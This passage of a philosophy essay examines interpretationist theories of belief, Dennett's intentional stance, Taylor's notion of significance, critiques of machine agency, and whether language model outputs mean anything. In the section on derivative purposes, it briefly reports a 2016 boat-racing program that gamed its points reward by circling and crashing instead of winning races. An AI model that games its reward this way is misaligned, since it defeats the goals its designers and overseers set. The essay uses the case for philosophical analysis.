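Lewis also asked whether the principles determine a single answer. He accepted indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises do equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He also accepted that the meanings of whole sentences may not settle the meanings of their parts. In Quine's most famous example, a linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", with changes elsewhere to compensate. But Lewis denied that two interpretations could disagree about what Karl believes and both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".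 He called this a creed, and he gave no argument that the missing constraints exist. Quine had denied that there is always one correct translation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this conclusion to beliefs.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had posed the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". Karl, the person being interpreted, is not a unique being, so an account of his mind should also consider others of his kind. An interpreter may therefore need to decide what kind of thing she is interpreting before she can say what it believes.

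### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett gave his first professional talk at Princeton in December 1970, with Davidson and Lewis in the audience, as he recalls in his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015). The talk was titled "Intentional Systems", and its main example was a chess-playing computer.

Someone who wants to predict what a chess computer will do when a pawn attacks its queen could take any of three stances. She could take the *physical stance* and calculate the next state of every circuit from the present one and the laws of physics. She could take the *design stance*, assume that each part does what its designers meant it to do, and go through the program line by line. Or she could take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. Such a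 player would probably move the queen, defend against the threat, or make a bigger threat. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* gives everyday examples of the first two stances. We take the physical stance towards the weather and the design stance towards a computer whose functions we know.

Prediction from the program fails if a part of the computer breaks. Prediction from the computer's supposed reasons fails then too, and also if the designers did their work badly, since a faulty program may leave its queen open to capture. But predicting from reasons takes far less work, and Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict from the other two stances.

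In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations to the intentional stance, since they rest on deeper and wider principles and can be more precise. One possible answer is that chemistry cannot explain some movements, but Bennett says nobody believes this any more. Another is that the choice needs no justification. A third, which Dennett sometimes gives, is that we often don't know the chemistry. This would be a poor basis for a theory of belief, because the computer would lose its beliefs whenever an engineer learned enough about its circuits. Bennett's own answer, which he had already given for goal laws, is that talk of thoughts and wants can unite events that have nothing in common chemically.

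Dennett's best answer is close to Bennett's. In "True Believers" (1981) he imagined Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics. When a stockbroker places an order, they can calculate where every particle in his body will go. But unless they see him as wanting to buy shares, they will miss that he could have placed the same order in countless physically different ways. They lack real knowledge, even though their predictions are never wrong. Dennett's argument is very nearly Taylor's argument that different movements can be the same action.

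Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) tries to say what kind of reality this is. He printed six rectangles of 900 dots each. In each one the computer had alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, so that black and white bars appeared, and had then added random errors, at rates that ran from 1 per cent of the dots to 50 per cent. To record every dot separately takes 900 *bits*, or yes-or-no answers. Someone who has noticed the bars can instead record the rule and the exceptions. If each dot has probability q of being wrong, the exceptions need on average

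−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per dot. That comes to about 73 bits for the whole rectangle when one dot in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 when a quarter are wrong. When half are wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits and the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the list of every dot, whether or not anybody has found it.

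He applied this to the Game of Life, in which every square of an endless grid is on or off. At each step a square comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise goes off. A "glider", a pattern of five "on" squares, moves diagonally across the grid, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without working out each square. Programmers have shown that the grid can hold a working computer, so in principle it could hold one that plays chess against itself. The rules for the squares would determine every move, but predicting the next few moves from those rules alone would take a vast calculation. An observer who realised that the squares were playing chess could predict them fairly well by thinking about pawns and queens.

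According to Dennett, beliefs are patterns of this kind. An ascription of beliefs is true if it allows us to predict behaviour much more economically than a full physical description does, even if some of the predictions are wrong. He could therefore deny that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. This ascription fits all the lectern's behaviour, but we could already predict without it that the lectern would stay put.

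Jerry Fodor, Dennett's main opponent, thought that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain that cause behaviour. Dennett replied with the story of a programmer who complained that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, but no line of the program had that content, and the tendency resulted from many instructions working together. Fodor might reply that we are therefore speaking loosely when we say the program thinks so.

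Dennett has a good argument from compression that the pattern is real. A random list cannot be shortened, so if talk of queens and threats lets us predict a chess computer's moves with much less computation, the moves must have an order that such talk captures. But storms and traffic jams are real patterns too, and nobody thinks they have beliefs. To conclude that the chess computer has beliefs, Dennett also needs the premise that having beliefs is nothing more than showing a pattern that the intentional stance picks out. The mathematics of compression cannot establish that premise, but his comparison with centres of gravity helps to explain it. A chair's centre of gravity is not a fiction, even though it is not a small object inside the chair.

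Dennett also accepted more indeterminacy than Lewis did. Two observers may look at one of the messier rectangles, describe different patterns with different rates of error, and both predict better than chance. Similarly, two accounts of a person's beliefs might sometimes lead to different predictions, and there might be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter criterion based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. A short program could translate the circuit states of a real chess computer into positions on a board. One could also pair the successive states of a rock with the moves of a famous game, but only with a translation that listed every pairing, so the chess pattern would come from the list.

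### What Dennett took from Taylor

Dennett had read Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* as a student. He came to Oxford in the mid-1960s to work under Ryle. His foreword describes a discussion among graduate students about what it is to try to raise an arm that has gone to sleep. Dennett suggested finding out what science knew about the nervous system, and the others stared at him because they thought the question was what we would say about the arm.

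Dennett credits Taylor with suggesting a "centralist" theory, which explains behaviour by states of the brain instead of by direct links between stimuli and responses. He calls this an alternative that hardly anyone had examined. He imagined networks of nerve cells that learn by something like natural selection, so that the brain could respond to what a signal means without containing an inner agent who reads the signals. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he discusses the evolution of suitable structures first, then goal-directed behaviour, and then content and language.

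Dennett took from Taylor the idea that something between stimulus and response must have content, but he wanted to explain mechanistically how it gets that content. He could not accept Taylor's condition that the most basic explanation must mention goals, because a mechanistic explanation of content would then have implied that there was no content. He also separated explanations of what a person does from explanations of what parts of the brain do, a distinction he developed himself while trying to understand Ryle. For example, the woman at the meeting has a reason to raise her arm, and her brain cells enable her to act on it without having a reason themselves.

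### Two kinds of interpreter

Taylor and the interpretationists both found behaviourism's vocabulary too limited to describe what people do. In *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, Foxall argues that Skinner's radical behaviourism is defined by its attempt to account for behaviour without propositional attitudes, rather than by any ban on inner processes. By this definition, Davidson, Lewis and Dennett are as far from Skinner as Taylor is. Foxall thinks that Skinner's approach succeeds in predicting and controlling behaviour but has trouble explaining it.

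Taylor, Dennett and Davidson disagree, however, about how involved the interpreter must be in what she interprets. Taylor's interpreter must become something like a participant to tell an insolent bow from a respectful one. Dennett's can remain an outside observer, and a person who dislikes chess can predict a chess computer's moves as well as one who loves it, provided both understand the game. Davidson's view falls between the two. His interpreter starts as a stranger but has to use her own sense of what is reasonable and of what the world is like, and she cannot replace it with neutral measurements.

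This raises the problem of whose standards of rationality a charitable interpreter should use. Davidson and Lewis answer that we can only use our own, and Lewis asks rhetorically whether we had better "go by an opinion we don't hold". But the official at city hall was charitable in this way. He assumed that the rioters were sensible people pursuing their interests as he would have, and so he mistook a riot about humiliation for a bargaining move. A visitor from a bargaining society might make the same mistake about the Japanese village. Lewis's allowance for a different upbringing would help only if the interpreter already knew what difference that upbringing had made.

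Davidson can fairly reply that the sociologist is charitable too. She assumes that the rioters know who the police are, remember the searches, and can tell an apology from an insult. Without that much agreement, she could not have identified their grievance. Every interpreter must therefore assume general rationality, but this leaves open whether these people are bargaining or restoring their honour, since both can be rational. To decide that, she needs the local norms that Taylor emphasises. The two accounts conflict only if an interpretationist claims that general rationality is enough to settle what people are doing.

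Understanding and prediction are less distinct than they first appear. Taylor thought that human science is mainly about understanding past events, while Dennett justifies attributing beliefs by the predictions this allows. Yet the sociologist's reading of the riot gained support when the apology worked, and Davidson cared more about making sense of a speaker than about predicting her next remark. The two aims are easiest to separate with the chess computer. An observer can predict its moves by asking what would be best for it, without asking what losing would be like for it or whether losing matters to it.

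The deepest disagreement is about whether the interpreted being must also interpret itself. Taylor requires this of his self-interpreting animals, but Dennett's chess computer can want to win without any idea of itself as a player. Lewis's principles don't mention self-understanding either, though truthfulness requires Karl to have beliefs about what other speakers believe. Davidson is close to Taylor. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that only a creature that interprets others' speech can understand this. He later added that two speakers must respond to each other and to the same objects, which he called triangulation. By this standard neither the chess computer nor Bennett's monkeys have beliefs, even if attributing beliefs to them would predict their behavior well.

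Few dog owners find Davidson's argument persuasive, because a dog that digs for a bone and finds nothing seems to have expected the bone, whether or not it can think about its own expectation. But if expecting something in this way is enough for belief, an interpretationist must explain why a machine that revises its predictions after an error doesn't also have beliefs. Dennett would see no reason to deny that it does.

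The three interpretationists still rely on behaviour as evidence, but they describe it differently. Davidson starts from sentences that someone holds true, which are already more than noises. Lewis starts from raw movements and adds every physical fact about what goes on inside the person. Dennett looks for patterns in what a system does and is disposed to do. This leaves his view open to objections from critics, who have imagined machines that behave exactly like a thinking person but work in some absurd way inside.

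## What did Taylor and his allies think machines lack?

A chess computer can find the move that saves its queen, but most people doubt that losing the queen would matter to it. Taylor made this doubt central to his case against treating people as computing machines, which he set out in two essays, one on persons and one on psychology, in the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1985). Three American philosophers, Hubert Dreyfus, John Haugeland and Lynne Rudder Baker, reached related conclusions with different arguments. All four were thinking of programs that followed rules written by programmers. Some of what they said about the limits of machines has turned out to be false, but other claims they made don't depend on how well machines perform.

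### Beings to whom things matter

Taylor (1985), in *The concept of a person*, starts from the use of "person" in morals and law. A person has rights because of certain capacities, such as a sense of self, a notion of past and future, and the ability to make choices and adopt a plan of life. Someone with damaged capacities is still a person if she is the kind of being that can in principle have them. To have any of these capacities, a person must have her own point of view on things. Taylor adds that a person is "a being who can be addressed, and who can reply".

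A language model replies whenever anyone addresses it, in the sense that it produces a suitable answer. Taylor also wanted the reply to come from a point of view. He explained this in terms of *significance*, which is how things matter to a being from its own standpoint. Food and danger matter to a cat in this sense, but a phone's battery level doesn't matter to the phone, even though it displays a warning when the battery is low. *Mind and value* likewise describes minded creatures as beings for whom events can turn out well or badly because things matter to them.

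Taylor allowed that we speak of machines as having purposes, as when we say that an office computer is calculating the payroll. But he thought that these purposes belong to the people who built and use the machine, and he called them derivative. If somebody ran exactly the same program tomorrow to work out the digits of pi, the computer would be doing that instead, although nothing in it had changed. Taylor called a cat's purposes original, because a cat stalking a bird is doing so no matter what people use the cat for.

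### Purposes that come from someone else

A purpose can be derivative because it came from somebody else or because it still depends on somebody else. Only the second sense supports Taylor's argument, since many of our own purposes came from other people. Parents who want a musician in the family make their daughter practise the violin, and she may end up caring about music more than they do. Breeders and trainers give a guide dog its habit of stopping at kerbs, but the dog still has desires of its own, such as wanting food.

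Evolution gave the cat its taste for birds, but a defender of Taylor can say that natural selection has no purposes of its own to pass on. Dennett used the comparison between evolution and a designer to challenge the distinction between original and derived purposes. He imagined someone who wants to survive in a deep freeze until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry the freezer, find energy and avoid danger. The robot's goals all derive from its owner's. But genes stand in much the same relation to the animals that carry them, and if we have original purposes in spite of that, Dennett saw no reason to deny them to the robot.

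Taylor's payroll example suggests testing for continuing dependence by keeping the machine the same and changing what its users want. The payroll program fails this test at once. A chess program does better, because its moves will still protect the queen even if a shopkeeper runs it only to draw customers to his window. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. They wanted it to win races, but it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly while the boat crashed and caught fire, because that scored more. A law that mentions points explains the boat's behavior, which nobody had wanted.

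So only some machines are user-relative. Taylor could accept this and point out that catching fire did not matter to the program, which seems right. But then the program differs from the cat because things have no significance for it, and the fact that people assign purposes to machines explains much less of the difference than his example suggests.

### Planning and being ashamed

Taylor thought that people overlook significance because they hold a *representational* view of the person, which he traced to the seventeenth century. Taylor (1995) sums up the underlying theory of knowledge as "correct representation of an independent reality" and connects it to ideas about human agency. On this view of the person, an agent is a being that forms pictures of the world and acts on them. People surpass animals because they can picture more possibilities, calculate how to bring them about and plan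 further ahead. An observer can measure all these abilities by performance, so a machine that plans better than a cat would be closer to being a person than the cat is.

On Taylor's own view, an agent is a being to whom things matter, and people differ from animals mainly in what can matter to them. A cat and a woman can both fear falling. Suppose the woman at the meeting keeps her arm down because she wants a promotion and the chairman opposes the motion. The plan works, but she may still think she was a coward, and better planning would not have led her to that judgment.

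Taylor called judgements of this kind *strong evaluations*. The philosopher Arto Laitinen explains in *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity* that they are stable preferences based on differences in the worth of the options. Unlike a weak evaluation, such as preferring tea to coffee, a strong evaluation can be mistaken about an option's worth, which doesn't depend on anyone's response to it.

The two views are less opposed than Taylor's contrast implies, since the woman could not be ashamed unless she could represent the motion, the vote and her own motive. A defender of the representational view might go further and analyse her shame as a belief that she has fallen below a standard and a desire not to fall below it. But if "desire" means only a disposition to act, a chess program has something like it, and the analysis seems to leave out what is bad about shame. If "desire" means more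 than that, the analysis relies on the significance it was supposed to replace.

### Catching a ball without working it out

In the 1980s most cognitive psychologists held a scientific version of the representational view. They wanted to explain everyday skills by an underlying process that resembles a computation. Taylor's (1985) examples of such skills in *Cognitive psychology* are catching a ball and carrying on a conversation. He defines computing an answer as working it out in explicit steps. One defines the problem, divides it up if necessary, and applies procedures that the definition justifies. People do this when they cannot get the answer any other way, or when they want to show that it is right.

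Taylor denied that skilful action must always involve hidden reasoning. Someone catching a ball is not aware of any steps, and although a physicist could calculate where she should put her hand, that doesn't show that she calculated it. A soap film on a bent wire settles into a shape that a mathematician may need several pages to find, and nobody concludes that the film has solved the equations. Something in the catcher's nerves and muscles must explain the catch, but it need not take the form of reasoning.

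The physicist Seville Chapman had shown in 1968 how little a fielder needs to calculate. Suppose a ball flies straight towards him with horizontal speed u, and air resistance is negligible. If he is standing where it will come down, the angle α at which he has to look up at it satisfies

tan α = gt / 2u,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since someone hit the ball. So tan α grows at a steady rate. If it grows faster and faster, the ball will land behind him, and if its growth slows down, the ball will land in front. A fielder who runs so as to keep the growth steady will reach the right place without ever working out where that place is.

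A cognitive psychologist can answer that the fielder's brain must still register how fast the angle is changing and adjust his legs accordingly, which is computation in a wider sense than Taylor's. Taylor's argument refutes the claim that skill *has to* consist of hidden explicit reasoning, but only research on the brain can show what kind of process skill involves.

Taylor had another reason to distrust appeals to hidden reasoning. De Sousa (1988), in *Seizing the Hedgehog by the Tail*, quotes his remark that "to formulate the significance of something, to make it explicit, is to alter it". The man who admitted that his concern for standards was envy no longer felt it in the same way. If that is typical, a psychologist who writes out what someone tacitly understands produces something new rather than copying down statements that were already in the person's head. This applies better to conversation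 than to catching a ball, since the ball's path stays the same when a fielder learns to describe it.

Language models support Taylor's view that a skill can exist without rules, but they also weaken his case against machines. They often find a tactful tone, though no programmer has given them rules for tact. Their hardware performs explicit arithmetic, but no single multiplication is a step in working out what would be tactful, so this isn't computation as Taylor defined it. However, if a person can have a skill without rules, a machine may too. De Sousa had already left open whether Taylor's objections would apply to "connectionist models", the usual name at the time for neural networks.

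### Dreyfus on relevance and the body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus made bolder claims about what machines would fail to do. He focused on relevance. Any situation contains countless facts, and a chess player or a listener attends to a few and leaves the rest in the background without examining and rejecting them. Dreyfus called this background the *outer horizon*, a term he took from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He thought computers could have nothing like it, because they must either take up a piece of information explicitly or miss it altogether.

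He also argued that we use our idea of a whole to recognise its parts. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first, and recognises the milk only when she correctly guesses what it is. She tries "milk" before "petrol" because she is in the middle of a meal. Programs of the time, by contrast, had to identify each element separately before combining them.

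Speech was Dreyfus's most striking case. The same sound waves can be heard as different speech sounds, depending on what the listener expects the speaker to mean. The programs he knew of could tell apart between twenty and a hundred sound patterns, and he wrote that "further progress is unlikely". He was right that the problem was hard, but software now transcribes ordinary conversation between strangers, partly by using the rest of the sentence to decide what a sound was. Similarly, a language model starts with a fixed set of numbers for "bank", then changes them according to whether the surrounding text is about rivers or loans. This does much of what Dreyfus thought a computer could not do, although it is not quite what he meant by a whole that gives its parts their meaning, because the parts have some identity of their own at the start.

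Dreyfus thought we can tell what is relevant because we have bodies. He suggested that what distinguishes people from machines is "an involved, self-moving, material body", and that detached, logical thinking grows out of practical activity. Language models have no bodies, yet they can usually find the passage in a long contract that bears on a question. Dreyfus could reply that they learned this from text written by people with bodies. That is true of today's models, but learning the ability from such text doesn't mean they lack it.

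In the first part of *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) criticised research from 1957 to 1967, as the contents list shows. He later said that research based on the assumption that people produce intelligence "using facts and rules" had reached a dead end "for the time being at least" (quoted in Ábrahám, 2025, *Personhood in the digital realm*). Ábrahám points out that Dreyfus did not declare even this kind of artificial intelligence impossible.

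### Computers that do not care

Haugeland's view was closer to Taylor's. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) he argued that the trouble with computers is that they don't care about anything. He thought that someone following a story or a conversation may have to draw not only on general knowledge but also on concern for her own life and for the sort of person she is. Suppose a man in a story finds a wallet in an empty street, keeps it for a week, and then walks ten miles to return it. A reader understands him because she can imagine living with the shame of having kept it, but a program has no life in which it could be ashamed of anything.

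If Haugeland meant that a program could not explain such a story, language models have proved him wrong. They can explain the walk and how the story would change if the wallet had been empty. He could still say that they do not understand it, since someone can describe shame correctly without ever having felt it. But then he is counting caring as part of understanding, and no answers, however good, could count against him. He would need to explain why understanding a story should include caring, when a historian can understand a feud without caring who wins.

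### Baker on the word "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that machines are not agents because an agent must be able to form intentions and machines cannot. On Baker's account, forming intentions requires a first-person perspective that nothing else can replace, and machines have no such perspective.

She supports the second premise with a story. J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, loses his memory after a blow to the head and becomes a sheep farmer in Vermont. He reads in the papers about the missing J. Johnson and comes to believe that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since either belief can be true or false without the other, no name or description can replace "I". Intending something requires thinking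 of oneself as "I". If Jones intends to go home, he connects going home with himself, not just with a man who happens to be Jones.

Baker thinks that when a computer prints "I", the word functions as just another name. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which answered questions about a world of toy blocks, used "I" to refer to SHRDLU. Baker compares this to a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". She also imagines a computer, Q, that answers correctly when it has to call itself "Q" but describes another computer, R, whenever its answer has to begin with "I". By contrast, a woman who says "I have heartburn" cannot be mistaken about whose pain it is, even if she is really having a heart attack.

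Baker also denied that anyone could program a first-person perspective. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he still didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. There is no rule for how many facts about himself a person needs before he can conclude "it was me". This shows that people don't deduce their first-person beliefs from facts about someone who happens to be them. But a baby doesn't acquire a first-person perspective by deduction either. Some process in the growing brain produces it, so Baker's argument doesn't rule out that training could produce one in a network.

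The example of Q is also weaker than it looks. Small children sometimes say "you" when they mean themselves, and we conclude that they have not mastered the pronoun, not that they lack a point of view. The woman with heartburn cannot mistake whose pain it is because there is someone she takes herself to be. The example was supposed to settle whether there is anything Q takes itself to be.

According to Baker, better hardware would make a difference only if computers could be in situations like Johnson's, which nobody can describe without first-person language. It isn't hard to imagine a computer in such a situation. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the one making the mess. A warehouse robot might follow a trail of oil in the same way, looking for the leaking robot to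 send it for repair. If it then stopped, checked its own tank and drove to the workshop, we couldn't explain why it stopped by saying "it believed that robot 7 was leaking", because it might have believed this all along without registering that it was robot 7.

Baker could answer that an engineer can explain the stop without mentioning beliefs, but a physiologist might one day explain Perry's behaviour the same way. The robot's behaviour would pass her test, but she did not think behaviour could settle the matter. She held that no list of observable conditions is enough for a first-person perspective, though she added that we might conceivably be justified in attributing one to a machine. She was willing to attribute a rudimentary self-consciousness to chimpanzees that recognise themselves, based on experiments.

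### Life, feeling or organisation

Taylor's claim about significance has held up better than Dreyfus's forecasts because no machine's performance could refute it. This also makes the claim hard to apply, since we can't say that a machine lacks significance until we know what significance requires.

Laitinen (2008), in *Personhood as strongly valued*, concludes that on Taylor's view machines could become persons only by first becoming living beings. On this reading, persons live in a "space of concerns", responding to the world and to each other. Other animals also have a world, though not a moral one, while "machines do not have a world".

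Life might be necessary because a living thing has to keep itself going, so food and warmth are good for it whether or not anyone else wants it to survive. But this reason seems to concern how living things are organised. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde define an agent by such features. An agent marks itself off from its surroundings, it is a source of activity, and its activity can succeed or fail by a norm of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar succeeds when the sugar helps to maintain the process that produces the swimming. None of these conditions requires cells, so a machine that had to find its own fuel and rebuild its own parts might meet them. A language model in a data centre apparently does not, because technicians keep the power on whether its answers are good or bad.

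The bacterium is also a problem for this proposal. It has purposes that no user gave it, but few people would say that sugar matters to it as dinner matters to a cat. Many would say this is because the cat can feel hungry. If significance requires feeling, then nothing matters to a machine unless it is conscious, and neither skilful answers nor self-repair will establish that it is.

Strong evaluation gives some reason to doubt that feeling is all that counts, since a woman too exhausted to feel anything can still judge that she behaved like a coward. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* uses a related distinction of Warren Quinn's, between duties to promote others' welfare and duties to respect rational agents' authority over their own lives, even when they live them imprudently. If a being could direct its life without feeling anything, we might owe it respect although nothing could hurt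 it. It is harder to say whether its plans would *matter* to it. Taylor's examples all concern beings that feel, so we can't tell from them what would be left if the feeling had never been there.

Laitinen himself does not accept the requirement of life. In *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* (2007), he holds that persons need not be "biologically living things at all", provided that they have enough of the relevant capacities, such as self-consciousness, deliberation and a sense of value. He mentions a living person whose organs surgeons replace one by one with artificial ones. If she went on keeping her promises and regretting her mistakes, it would be odd to claim that things stopped mattering to her with the last operation. But she began as a living being, so the case doesn't show that things could matter to something built as a machine. The British sociologist Margaret Archer, whom Ábrahám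 compares with Dreyfus, was readier to suppose that they could, and asked whether people and robots might become friends.

Taylor had allowed that a future science of the brain might need concepts of purpose, which means that things can matter to a physical object. The natural way to find out what this takes would be to try to build another such object. De Sousa therefore suggested that, by the logic of his own position, Taylor ought to stop criticising cognitive science and start building a robot. De Sousa thought Taylor could escape this conclusion only narrowly.

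## Do a machine's words mean something because of our practices or its own intentions?

A traveller can use a phrasebook to ask for the station, although nothing matters to the phrasebook. Its sentences mean something because people wrote them in a language that other people speak. If meanings belong to shared practices, as Taylor said of intersubjective meanings, a language model's text may be meaningful in the same way, without the model meaning anything by it. But unlike a phrasebook, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before.

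### From photocopies to new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has called language models a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into *bibliotechnism*, adding that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is right, a model's text can have only *derived meaning*. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning, because an agent produced them. A photocopy of her page has derived meaning, because its marks descend causally from hers. This holds even if nobody intended to make the copy. If the page blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

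Next, imagine a program that picks single words at random from a large body of human writing and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy, so whenever the program prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare. But if it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald hold that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together by accident.

A third program takes a whole sentence and replaces the name in it with another. It might turn the biographer's sentence into "Plato was born in 1564". This is meaningful, though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The words are copies, and the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure that joins them. A new sentence can therefore inherit its words and its structure from different sources.

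Grammar alone doesn't guarantee meaning, since "Tuesday buttered its own altitude" is grammatical. Lederman and Mahowald propose *intelligibility* instead. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it using the conventions of the language. Language models trained on intelligible writing produce intelligible writing, and they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this view, a model's new sentences inherit their meaning because the model is sensitive to intelligibility in this way. False sentences inherit meaning too, so a model that gets Shakespeare's birthday wrong has still produced a sentence about Shakespeare.

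### A name that nobody had used

This explanation requires each word to get its meaning from an earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person, and state facts about them without revealing who they were. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, grew paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody in the training data had called him that, the name cannot have inherited its reference from the data. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*.

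In their second example, someone asks a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe it using those names. They report no test of this task, but judge from other researchers' results that models could do it. No earlier text could refer to the parts of the picture, because they didn't exist until the model drew them.

A bibliotechnist can look for a human intention somewhere else. The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it, but models that nobody has rated can invent names too. The developers might intend whatever the model writes to be English, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to report temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But suppose one team builds a model for conversation and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first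 team's model could produce a name for Robespierre. The user might intend the new name to stand for whomever the text describes. But a random process could produce the same request by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald think the model's new name would still refer. They think the bibliotechnist's best hope is to appeal to the reader.

If the model has intentions, the problem disappears. On a standard theory from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular individual. A woman who calls her brother "Martin" in her memoirs to protect him does this. The model would likewise have intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and an interpretationist can credit it with that intention if doing so explains enough of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.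 They also have some sympathy for the reply that the new names don't refer at all.

The example of Marion Starlight is weaker evidence than they suggest. People often introduce a name in writing by saying who bears it, and a model can pick up that practice along with the words. The sentences around "Marion Starlight" have derived meaning and describe Robespierre well enough for a historian to recognise him. A bibliotechnist can therefore say that the name refers to whoever fits the description. This reply fails only where the description doesn't single out one person. Suppose that everything in the story had been equally true of Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. A human author could still have meant Robespierre, but if the model had no intention, the name would have referred to neither man.

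### Words that refer through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose some ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Gödel proved this, so the one thing Luke thinks he knows about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other speakers know the difference.

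Sceptics often argue that a model trained on text has access only to the shapes of words, and that shapes can't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these shapes have histories. Luke didn't need to meet Peano or know how the name reached him for his word to refer to Peano, so a model doesn't need to either. They think the important question is whether a model belongs to our speech community. They leave it open, though they think models look much more like Luke than like the ants. They also distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything.

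They support this with the story of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English entirely from a screen. When he writes "Get me out of here!", most people would say he has joined our speech community. This shows that a speaker can refer to things he has never perceived. But we may count Izzy as a speaker because he is a human being who wants to get out, so the story doesn't show whether we should count a system that wants nothing as a speaker.

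In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a history of use is not enough to give a machine's words meaning. Kripke himself required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to name his pet aardvark that is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it must be simple enough for a small child to have.

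Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees a cricket bat and thinks she means that. Most people would still say that she was wrong, so her intention determined what she said. If a model printed the sentence, they argue, nothing would determine which kind of bat it was about. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same numbers whichever kind the text is about. As the example of "bank" showed, this is true only of the first step. A model may also go on to write about wings and insects. An interpretationist would take that as evidence of what the model meant, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it shows only how readers will naturally take the words. They accept that people can learn things from a model's text even if it is meaningless.

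Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the focus on the speaker. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) they hold that theories of reference wrongly include features of human beings among the requirements on meaning. They propose, roughly, to interpret a machine's words in whatever way would give the interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald object by imagining a frog that croaks only on nights before rain and whose croak sounds like the word "rain". A listener could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but the frog hasn't used an English word. Cappelen and Dever could meet this objection by adding Mandelkern and Linzen's condition about history. The croak would fail that condition because it has no history in English, whereas almost all the words in the sentences about Marion Starlight have one.

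A machine's words can therefore have meaning fairly easily, and we can learn little about the machine from the fact that they do. When a woman raises her arm to vote, the practice of voting gives the gesture its meaning, but she also helps keep that practice going.

### Who can be held to a promise?

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains what it is to take part in a practice in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his view, anyone who asserts something takes on a *commitment* to it, including a responsibility to give reasons if asked. A speaker who can give good reasons is also *entitled* to the claim. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) illustrates the difference with two of Brandom's examples. Someone committed to the claim that a figure is a rectangle is also committed to the claim that it is a polygon. A colourful sunrise entitles a sailor to say that a storm is probable, but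 a rising barometer may take that entitlement away. Speakers "keep score" by tracking what each of them is committed and entitled to. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things makes no claim, because it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green".

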